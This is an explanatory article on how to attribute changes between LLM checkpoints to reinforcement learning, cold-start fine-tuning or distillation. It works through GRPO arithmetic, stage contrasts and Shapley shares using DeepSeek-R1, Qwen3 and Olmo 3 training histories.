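# Separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of cold-start fine-tuning and distillation when comparing model checkpoints

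## What a comparison of a base model with a finished reasoning model measures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it gives its answer. Developers first train a network to predict text, then put it through several further rounds of training, together called post-training. Each round has its own data and its own rule for changing the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point, and the base model is the checkpoint from before post-training begins.

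Researchers often compare a base model with the finished model to see what reinforcement learning (RL) changed. In RL, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. RL is usually only one of several kinds of training between the two checkpoints, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

### Training on text from elsewhere

All the stages change the weights in the same basic way, by making the tokens (words or pieces of words) of some text more or less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from DeepSeek, expressed several post-training methods in one formula whose main variables are where the text comes from and how strongly each token counts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to pretraining.

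In pretraining, the text is a corpus of up to trillions of tokens, and every token has a weight of one. The resulting model continues text in the manner of its corpus. It has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions.

Mid-training usually keeps that rule and narrows the data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge between the broad corpus and the tasks of post-training, typically built from higher-quality or instruction-formatted text. Mid-training is fully documented for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A mid-trained model is still called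 a base model, so a base model may have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning before post-training starts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a response to reproduce the response token by token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for reasoning models. The response is a long rationale followed by the final answer, and the loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens. Every token has a weight of one, so a mistaken step in the rationale counts as much as a sound one. The resulting model writes long working in the style of its examples. When developers use SFT to prepare a model for RL, the stage is called cold-start fine-tuning. The number of examples varies widely. DeepSeek collected thousands for the cold start of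 its R1 model, whereas the SFT set for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think has about 2.25 million.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. Preferred tokens get a positive weight and rejected tokens an equally large negative one, and these weights are largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In standard DPO the pairs are a fixed dataset, so the model does not try out new answers as it changes.

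### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model writes the solutions itself, and the program checks them to determine the reward. The most common update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It scores each solution relative to the others the model wrote for the same question.

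Suppose the model writes eight solutions to one problem, and two are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each solution an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

- each right solution: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong solution: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every token in a solution is weighted by that solution's advantage. The update makes the two right solutions more probable, including any clumsy or irrelevant steps in them, and makes the six wrong ones less probable. The full rule also uses clipping, so that moving a token's probability beyond a set range in one update brings no further gain in the objective. The original version also penalises drift from a reference model.

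If all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to this part of the update. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals the average direction that favours the right solutions minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones, all multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k right solutions out of G, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. It is 0.433 in the example and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four of the eight solutions are right.

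Because of this arithmetic, RLVR depends heavily on the checkpoint it starts from. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of groups. If an earlier round of SFT had raised its success rate to 25%, that share would drop to about 10%, and far more groups would provide a training signal in the same RL run. The loss of signal is also large in practice. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

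The name RLVR also covers several recipes. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. The reward can also include more than correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which went from base model to RL with no SFT in between. Its training sampled sixteen answers per question and added a reward for format, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy. Some of what such a run changes is therefore how the model lays out its answer.

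### Training on another model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Different forms of distillation resemble different stages above, which is one reason the labels on released models can be misleading.

In the simplest form of distillation, a teacher model writes responses and the student learns to reproduce them. The training step is ordinary SFT, except that the teacher wrote the text. Much cold-start fine-tuning is distillation in this sense. Ettinger and colleagues generated reasoning for Olmo 3's SFT data with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both of which had been trained with RL. A score increase during Olmo 3's SFT stage may therefore be partly due to the RL performed on those two models, rather than to any performed on Olmo 3.

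A richer form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens, whereas SFT gives it only the one token that appears in the text (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Both forms can use fixed text, but then the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation addresses that. The student writes the response and the teacher scores it token by token. In the version *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes, each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69; if those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, it is −1.39. As in RL, the student trains on its own text and the update has the same form, but no checker is involved. The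 student moves towards the teacher's behaviour, right or wrong, and gets a signal even on problems where all its attempts fail.

### The total as a sum of stage contrasts

Let M be any measurement on a model: accuracy on a test, average length of response, rate of refusals. Let c₀ be the base model and c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ the checkpoints after each later stage. The stage contrast is the difference in M between the checkpoints just before and just after one stage. The contrasts add up to the total difference:

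M(cₙ) − M(c₀) = [M(c₁) − M(c₀)] + [M(c₂) − M(c₁)] + … + [M(cₙ) − M(cₙ₋₁)]

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The equation holds regardless of how training works, but every checkpoint must be measured the same way. This is hard because base models often fail to follow a plain question-and-answer format. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) gave their base checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt and their trained models none. With this design, the total also includes the effect of changing the prompt.

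A base-versus-final comparison supplies the left-hand side of the equation and nothing else. Any number of combinations on the right would fit it. Consider two invented pipelines that begin at the same test score and end at the same test score:

| Checkpoint | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 20 |
| After SFT | 62 | 15 |
| After RL | 70 | 70 |

In both pipelines, the final model scores 50 points higher than the base model. In pipeline A, the developers fine-tuned on a large set of a stronger model's solutions, which added 42 points, and RL added 8. In pipeline B, they fine-tuned on a small cold-start set to teach a format, which lowered the score by 5 points, and RL added 55. Crediting RL with 50 points would overstate RL's contribution about sixfold in pipeline A and understate it by 5 points in pipeline B.

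The effects of training stages can also cancel out in real pipelines. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think after SFT, after DPO, after RL, and after a longer continuation of the same RL run. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the scores are 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 and 69.1. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the last one would show no change, although DPO added 9.5 points and RL then removed them. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores are 73.5, 76.0, 76.8 and 80.6. The full RL run accounts for only 4.6 points of the final score, and the model scored 73.5 before DPO or RL began. RL's measured effect also depends on when the developers stop training. Of those 4.6 points, 3.8 came after the original run's 750 steps, when the team continued to 2,300.

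Few developers publish enough checkpoints to allow this subtraction. *BODHI* (2026) notes that popular vendors do not release intermediate post-training checkpoints, so its researchers trained most of their own. Missing checkpoints matter more when stages repeat, as in R1, whose pipeline alternates SFT and RL twice. Even with a complete set, the subtraction measures each stage's effect only within the pipeline the developers ran. In pipeline A, it measures the effect of RL after that particular fine-tuning, and the same RL run on the base model could have produced a quite different number.

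### Why the attribution matters

Much of the argument about reasoning models is over whether RL creates abilities, reveals ones that the base model rarely showed, or only makes the model favour answers it could already produce. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If RL raises accuracy on a single try (pass@1) but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k, it has probably only made the model favour correct answers it could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early result of this kind, in which RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not pass@k. It compared an SFT model with the same model after RL, which is a proper stage contrast. But the RL questions came from the SFT data, so the model had already trained on solutions to them.

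Bansal and colleagues tested whether the effect of RL depends on the training that precedes it. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model, applied different recipes to its checkpoints, and tested the results on grade-school mathematics problems. When RL followed SFT, pass@32 rose substantially during SFT and then fell slightly during RL. When they applied RL directly to the same base checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Comparing only the base and final models in the SFT-then-RL pipeline would therefore show a wider range of solvable problems, and readers might wrongly credit RL. Readers might also blame RL for losses caused by SFT, which lowered scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them essentially unchanged. The results show that RL's measured effect can depend on the preceding stage, but the pattern may not hold for the largest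 systems, because the models were small (a second had four billion parameters) and their pretraining was heavy in mathematics.

Pretraining can have a similar influence. Zhang and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL did not raise pass@128 on problems within the range covered by pretraining, but it did on harder ones, as long as the RL training problems lay just beyond that range. They argue that earlier studies disagreed largely because nobody could tell which problems the pretraining data had covered.

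The same question arises for dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers need to know whether an unwanted tendency came from a teacher's text or from the reward, because that determines whether they need to change the data or the reward. There is much less evidence for dispositions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, that compared the internal activations of base models with those of their descendants. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, models trained by RL alone scored at least 0.9998 on average, and distilled models scored between 0.79 and 0.96. The paper draws no general conclusion about RL from this, since those RL checkpoints had barely changed from their base models.

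## Which models were trained by reinforcement learning and which only on its outputs

A stage contrast needs two checkpoints, one trained directly from the other. Such a pair can be hard to find because a model has two ancestries. Its weight ancestry is the sequence of checkpoints its weights came from. Its data ancestry is the set of models that wrote, rewrote or selected its training text, along with whatever shaped those models. RL may have updated the model's own weights, or it may have shaped another model whose answers this one learned to reproduce.

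Papers often summarise a pipeline as a list of stages, such as SFT, RL, SFT, RL. The list doesn't show which weights each stage started from, since a stage can continue from the previous checkpoint or restart from an older one. That detail is usually in a training appendix. The origin of the training data is harder to trace. For each SFT stage, a researcher has to find out which model wrote the responses, how the developers had trained that model, and who edited and filtered the responses.

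### The two lines of weights in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1 was trained from the same base rather than from R1-Zero's weights, but its training data included text generated by R1-Zero.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek prepared that text by collecting thousands of reasoning prompts and sampling several R1-Zero answers to each. It kept the answers with correct results and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, then cleaned up the reasoning and wrote fuller summaries. Human annotators also rewrote some reasoning traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote further traces by following those examples, and people checked its output.

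Cold-start fine-tuning changed R1's writing style. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style for the cold-start data because users find it more engaging, and the paper attributes R1's vivid reasoning style mainly to such engineering choices. A comparison of V3-Base with R1 would show the new style as clearly as the gains in accuracy, so a reader could easily credit RL with both.

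DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start data and ran RL on the result until it converged. To build most of the next dataset, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from this RL checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. This procedure, called rejection sampling, gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. The team added about 200,000 samples on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, some reused from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. The full set had 804,745 samples, including 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code and 177,812 in the general category.

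The second SFT stage restarted from V3-Base. Both versions of the paper agree on this. The original describes retraining V3-Base on the 800,000 samples for two epochs (passes through the data), and the training appendix of the revised version gives V3-Base as the starting point for both SFT stages, with two to three epochs. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, read the pipeline the same way: the RL-trained model supplies data for a new start from the original checkpoint. A second RL stage, covering both reasoning and general requests, completed R1. With DeepSeek's labels for the intermediate checkpoints, the weights form two separate lines:

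- V3-Base → cold-start SFT → Dev1 → first RL stage → Dev2
- V3-Base → second SFT → Dev3 → second RL stage → R1

The first RL stage influenced R1 only through generated text used as training data, and it never updated the weights that became R1. R1-Zero's influence is even more indirect because it passed through two rounds of generated text.

The difference in weights between the base model and R1 is therefore:

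R1 − V3-Base = (change during the second SFT) + (change during the second RL stage)

The first RL stage influenced the direction of the SFT change through the training data, but subtracting weights cannot isolate that influence. The SFT run took roughly 12,600 updates (two epochs over 804,745 samples at the paper's batch size of 128), so the difference between V3-Base and R1 reflects a good deal of fine-tuning as well as RL. R1-Zero is the better model for studying the effects of RL, because RL made every change between it and V3-Base. Comparing Dev3 with R1 would isolate the second RL stage, but DeepSeek released only R1-Zero, R1 and six distilled models, not the Dev checkpoints.

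The restart also makes the test scores that DeepSeek reports for each checkpoint harder to interpret. Dev3 was trained from V3-Base, not from Dev2, so the gap between their scores is a difference between the end points of two training routes and does not measure the effect of the second SFT stage on Dev2.

### Distilled models and their teachers

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models, the R1-Distill series, and applied no RL to them. The starting points were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek lists all six as base models, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had already been through Meta's post-training. Comparing that model with its R1-Distill descendant therefore means using a fine-tuned assistant as the baseline.

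The usual description of the series, "distilled from DeepSeek-R1", which DeepSeek also uses, is slightly inaccurate too. According to DeepSeek's account of the dataset, the first RL checkpoint generated the reasoning samples, before R1's second RL stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If that account is right, that stage's safety training could not have reached the distilled models through this data. Their refusals of dangerous requests must have another source, perhaps the general samples from DeepSeek-V3's pipeline.

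Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models differently depending on their size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four post-training stages for the two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B: cold-start SFT, RL on reasoning, a second SFT stage, and RL on general tasks. The stages have nearly the same names as R1's, but unlike R1's, Qwen's second SFT stage continued from the RL checkpoint, so both RL stages updated the weights that Qwen released. The difference between the base and final weights therefore combines the updates from four stages, compared with two for R1.

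The Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B without RL, first on responses from larger models and then by on-policy distillation with either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. Both possible teachers had been through RL. The team used this method for all six of its smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. A researcher who compares Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B to learn how size changes a behaviour is therefore also comparing a distilled model with an RL-trained one.

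A rule learned from one release may not hold for the next. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a related family that also takes images, describes the same distillation for small models and then an RL stage. The developers filtered the RL data separately "for training each model", which suggests that the small models in this family were themselves trained by RL.

QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, wrote the candidate answers for the larger Qwen3 models' cold-start data. Qwen trained QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B by SFT and then RL, but has not published where the SFT data came from, so this history can't be traced further back. Scores labelled "QwQ-32B" may also belong to QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier release. Cetin and colleagues list "QwQ-32B" with scores of 50.0, 90.6 and 54.5 on three tests, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports exactly those scores for QwQ-32B-Preview.

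Less is public about gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) classes it as directly trained by RL, with techniques from the same family as those behind OpenAI's o3. The paper adds that its safety training used deliberative alignment, which first uses SFT to teach the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them, then RL with rewards from a judge model. So the RL-trained model in the study also had SFT. OpenAI has not released its base model, and outsiders cannot compare the model before and after any stage of its training.

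| Model | Base | SFT data source | Own RL stage | RL-derived data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | No SFT | Yes | None reported in post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | First RL checkpoint for reasoning; mostly DeepSeek-V3's pipeline for the rest | Yes, after the second SFT | Yes |
| R1-Distill series | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 Instruct | The same 800,000 samples | No | Yes |
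| Qwen3-32B and 235B-A22B | Their own Qwen3 base models | QwQ-32B, then each model's own RL checkpoint, plus curated data | Yes, two | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Larger models' responses, then a teacher's token probabilities | No | Yes |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Not published | Yes | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not released | Not published | Yes | Unknown |

The last column covers post-training only. Qwen also used earlier models, including Qwen2.5-Math, to generate trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text. The Qwen3 report does not specify which versions of those models were used, so the base models may already have been trained on some text from RL-trained models.

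### How results on distilled models become claims about reinforcement learning

During R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. The R1 paper's account of that stage reports that the reward slightly reduced performance in experiments. According to the revised version's appendix, those experiments were on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although a reader of the account would naturally assume they were on R1. DeepSeek ran RL on the distilled model with and without the language reward. With it, results were similar in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

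This is a real effect of RL on a small distilled model, but it may not carry over to R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger and had a different starting point. According to the appendix, the 7B model shares R1's cold-start data, but according to the rest of the paper, it was trained on the later 800,000 samples. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language reasoning from both sets, and the later set also came from a checkpoint already trained with the language reward. Even the run without the reward may therefore have started with some of the reward's effect, which would make the measured loss in performance too small.

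More often, the mistake comes from the term "reasoning model". Yamaguchi and colleagues studied how such models decide whether to refuse harmful requests. Three of their four models were distilled: two from the R1-Distill series, and Qwen3-8B. The paper states this and limits one of its main findings to distilled models, but its title and several of its conclusions refer to reasoning models in general. A reader who takes that term to mean RL-trained models will credit RL with results that come mostly from imitation.

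In their results on 32 selected prompts per model, the first few sentences of reasoning largely determined whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B would refuse, and often the first sentence was enough. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually. This contrast cannot be attributed to RL, because the two models also differ in architecture, base model and safety training. But it is a reason not to assume that a finding about refusal in a distilled model holds for an RL-trained one.

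Confusing R1 with R1-Zero leads to a similar error. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits DeepSeek-R1 with showing that "reward alone can grow reasoning". This is true of R1-Zero but not of the model called R1, whose pipeline included two SFT stages. The statement is fair as a summary of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, which introduced both models.

### Influence without an RL stage

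"No RL was applied" describes the training history of a model's weights. It is accurate for the R1-Distill models, but they still learned from text that RL had shaped.

Part of the influence comes through selection. In the earlier GRPO example, each right solution had a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rejection sampling followed by SFT gives right solutions a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the checker still determines which solutions the model learns from, but training no longer penalizes the wrong ones. Qwen3's second SFT stage was especially close to RL in this respect because its reasoning data consisted of selected answers from the same checkpoint that Qwen then fine-tuned, whereas the R1-Distill models were trained on answers generated by another model.

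The teacher's RL also affects the kind of text it produces. Cetin and colleagues tested this by giving a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the question and its solution, and training it by RL to write explanations. The reward was higher when a separate student model assigned the known solution a high probability after reading the explanation. A second part of the reward penalised steps that the student would have considered unlikely given only the question. They then fine-tuned new students on the explanations, without using RL on the students.

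With 1,000 examples, a 32-billion-parameter student of this teacher scored 60.0 on the 2024 AIME. A student trained on the same number of examples from an existing distillation dataset scored 46.7, and the model they both started from scored 26.7. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the two students is four problems. On two larger tests, the gaps were 1.4 and 2.6 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the teacher's RL, because the teacher first went through a short SFT stage on an open reasoning dataset. Still, any effect the reward had on this teacher's students came through text, and a record of their own training would show only SFT.

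Distillation may also transfer behaviour other than accuracy. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning about a request for help with identity theft, and had both that model and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continue from them. They scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. When the opening was about working out how someone might commit the crime, the Llama model averaged 0.98 and the Qwen model 1.00. When it remarked that someone was asking how to commit it, they averaged 0.00 and 0.13. The two models have different weight ancestries but the same data ancestry, and the researchers suggest that both may have inherited the pattern from their teacher. But almost any model might continue these openings in this way, so students of an unrelated teacher would be a useful control.

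Flagship models can now be distilled too. DeepSeek says it trained its V4 series, released in April 2026, in two stages. It first trained separate specialists for different domains, each by SFT and then GRPO, and then combined them into one model by on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, reports more than ten specialists. Unless the combined model started from a specialist, RL influenced its weights only through the specialists' token probabilities. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 lists model dependencies as "N/A".

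## Defining the effect of the reinforcement learning stage

"The effect of RL" is ambiguous even when a researcher knows a model's complete training history. On the 2024 AIME, RL added 62.3, 15.0 or 1.7 points, depending on which pair of DeepSeek's checkpoints the researcher compares.

### Effects as differences between potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between two potential outcomes, the result with the treatment and the result without it. A doctor can observe only one of these for any patient, but a developer can observe both by copying a checkpoint and training only one of the copies with RL. Developers usually train only one pipeline, though, so they don't see what other pipelines would have produced.

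Let Y(s, r) be a model's score on some test. The value of s is 1 if the pipeline includes SFT and 0 if it does not, and r does the same for RL. If both are 1, SFT comes first. RL then has two simple effects:

- RL on the base model: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- RL after SFT: Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

The effect of RL after SFT is the difference between the checkpoints before and after the RL stage. For example, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how easily cues in a prompt sway a model's answer, and defines its "stage difference" as the change from the DPO checkpoint to the final RL checkpoint. Susceptibility to the cues rose in 12 of 13 tests. The paper also reports a null result for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the RL update to that model was tiny, so the result is weak evidence about RL at that size.

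When further stages follow RL, researchers may want its removal effect instead. This is the final model's score minus the score it would have had if the developers had skipped RL and run the later stages anyway. With a third index for a later stage:

removal effect = Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 1)

Later training can undo what RL did or build on it, so the removal effect can differ from the stage contrast. The two are equal when RL comes last, as in Olmo 3. They could differ greatly for the first RL stage of Qwen3-32B, because an SFT stage and another RL stage came after it.

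Which effect to measure depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to add RL to a fine-tuned model needs the effect of RL after SFT. A researcher asking whether reward alone can produce a behaviour needs the effect of RL on the base model. An auditor tracing a fault in a released model needs the removal effect, because the fault survived every later stage.

### The interaction and the Shapley value

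The interaction is the amount by which RL's effect changes when SFT has come first:

interaction = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

If it is negative, the two stages overlap, and each adds less when the other is present. If it is positive, each adds more.

Interactions between the starting checkpoint and RL can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave different SFT checkpoints identical RL training, and some of the stronger checkpoints finished well below weaker ones. If one checkpoint starts 10 points ahead of another and finishes 5 points behind, RL must have added 15 more points to the weaker one. The paper attributes the reversals to SFT data, which can be very different from the text the model writes during RL. Reweighting the SFT loss to correct for this difference raised pass@8 after RL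 by up to 30 percentage points on the 2025 AIME. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also warns that high SFT scores can be misleading about performance after RL.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, assigns each stage a single share anyway. It averages a stage's contribution over every order in which one could add the stages to the pipeline. With two stages:

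RL's share = ½ [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + ½ [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

SFT's share has the same form, and the two shares sum to the total gain. The calculation splits the interaction equally between the stages. Nothing about training requires an equal split, so the share is an accounting convention and is hard to interpret unless the interaction is reported with it. Each added stage also doubles the number of models required, so a four-stage pipeline like R1's would need 16.

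This average is over the orders in which the effects of SFT and RL are counted, not the orders in which the model is trained. Y(1, 1) always means SFT followed by RL, and training in the reverse order produces a different model. *SRFT* (2025) found that applying SFT after RL gave worse results on every benchmark than applying it before. A full account would need a fifth outcome for RL followed by SFT, which DeepSeek's results do not include.

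### A two-by-two calculation from DeepSeek-R1

The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* fill all four cells for the first part of its pipeline. V3-Base had neither stage, Dev1 had cold-start SFT, R1-Zero had RL, and Dev2 had both. On the 2024 AIME:

| | Without RL | With RL | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 15.6 (V3-Base) | 77.9 (R1-Zero) | +62.3 |
| With cold-start SFT | 59.0 (Dev1) | 74.0 (Dev2) | +15.0 |
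| Effect of SFT | +43.4 | −3.9 | Interaction: −47.3 |

RL added 62.3 points to the base model but only 15.0 to the SFT model. The Shapley shares are 38.65 points for RL and 19.75 for SFT, which sum to the total gain of 58.4.

The bottom row shows how much the stage contrast and the removal effect can differ for SFT. The stage contrast suggests that cold-start SFT was very valuable, since it raised the base model's score by 43.4 points. By the removal effect it appears slightly harmful, because R1-Zero, which skipped it and went straight to RL, finished 3.9 points above Dev2.

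Part of a negative interaction can come from the percentage scale, because a model at 59% has less room to improve than a model at 15.6%. A common correction is to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretch differences near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, RL's effect is 2.95 on the base model and 0.68 after SFT, so a large negative interaction remains.

The same calculation works for eight other tests on which DeepSeek reports V3-Base scores. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, DROP tests reading comprehension, and SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts. CLUEWSC is a Chinese language test, and the rest are multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

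| Test | V3-Base | Dev1 | R1-Zero | Dev2 | RL on base | RL after SFT | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 58.6 | 71.7 | 46.6 | 72.0 | −12.0 | +0.3 | +12.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 74.1 | 68.9 | 83.8 | +4.5 | +9.7 | +5.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.2 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 93.0 | −0.6 | +3.0 | +3.6 |
| C-Eval | 90.1 | 85.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 | +2.7 | +6.2 | +3.5 |
| DROP | 89.0 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 91.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
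| MMLU | 87.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 28.2 | +10.2 | +10.4 | +0.2 |
| CLUEWSC | 82.7 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.6 | +10.4 | −0.2 | −10.6 |

RL lowered the IF-Eval score by 12.0 points when applied to the base model (V3-Base to R1-Zero) but raised it very slightly when applied after SFT (Dev1 to Dev2). RL's Shapley share is −5.85, which matches neither result. A researcher with only the first pair of checkpoints would conclude that RL damages instruction-following, and one with only the second pair would conclude that it has no effect.

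The interaction is positive on seven of these tests, so the strong overlap on AIME is not typical. CLUEWSC resembles AIME, probably because all three trained models had reached about the same ceiling. The effect of RL depends least on the starting point on SimpleQA, where it is about 10 points from either one.

### Why the four models are not a clean experiment

A factorial experiment would apply the same SFT and the same RL in every combination. DeepSeek was building a product, so its four models also differ in ways other than whether they received SFT or RL.

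The most serious problem is that the cold-start data came from R1-Zero, which was itself trained with RL, so the "SFT only" cell already includes some of RL's effect. A model fine-tuned on cold-start data written by people, or by a model without RL, might have scored well below 59.0 on AIME and left more room for RL to improve the score.

The RL runs also differed. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek doubled its response length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when its scores jumped. The RL run that produced Dev2 kept the limit at 32,768 tokens and added a reward for using one language. DeepSeek gives no step count for that run, but it reports that training took 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. The Dev2 run was only part of R1's training, so it probably used less than half as much compute as R1-Zero.

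Prompts may differ as well. DeepSeek's table of base-model results has no AIME score, and the 15.6 is the starting point of R1-Zero's training curve. At that point the model had to put its reasoning and answer inside tags it had never trained on, so some of the 62.3 points could come from learning the format.

On AIME, all these differences probably make RL look stronger on the base model or weaker after SFT, so an experiment without them would probably find an overlap smaller than 47.3 points. The direction is harder to guess on the other tests. Each cell is a single training run, so the smaller interactions in the table could be run-to-run variation.

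### The later stages and the preference rewards

The second RL stage, which turned Dev3 into R1, adds another RL contrast. The table compares it with the earlier RL runs.

| Test | V3-Base to R1-Zero | Dev1 to Dev2 | Dev3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +62.3 | +15.0 | +1.7 |
| IF-Eval | −12.0 | +0.3 | +5.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | No base score | +5.7 | +25.5 |
| ArenaHard | No base score | −3.8 | +16.7 |

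SFT alone raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 78.1 in Dev3, a checkpoint whose weights RL had never updated. The SFT data included reasoning samples from Dev2, an RL-trained checkpoint that scored 74.0. The final RL stage then added only 1.7 points. Counting only direct updates to the weights, RL contributed almost nothing to R1's AIME score, but it also shaped most of the data behind the earlier 62.5-point gain.

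The large gains in the last stage were on tests of user preference. The score on ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to users' requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. It had fallen from 77.0 to 73.2 during the earlier RL stage, which rewarded correct reasoning and consistent language. The last stage also used reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people or other models would prefer. Crediting RLVR with the 16.7-point gain on ArenaHard would therefore be a mistake.

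DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. These rewards are the most likely cause of the ArenaHard gain, but DeepSeek reports no scores from step 1,300, which would separate their effect from that of the earlier steps. The gain may also overstate the improvement users would notice. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 judged using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward closely resembled the test.

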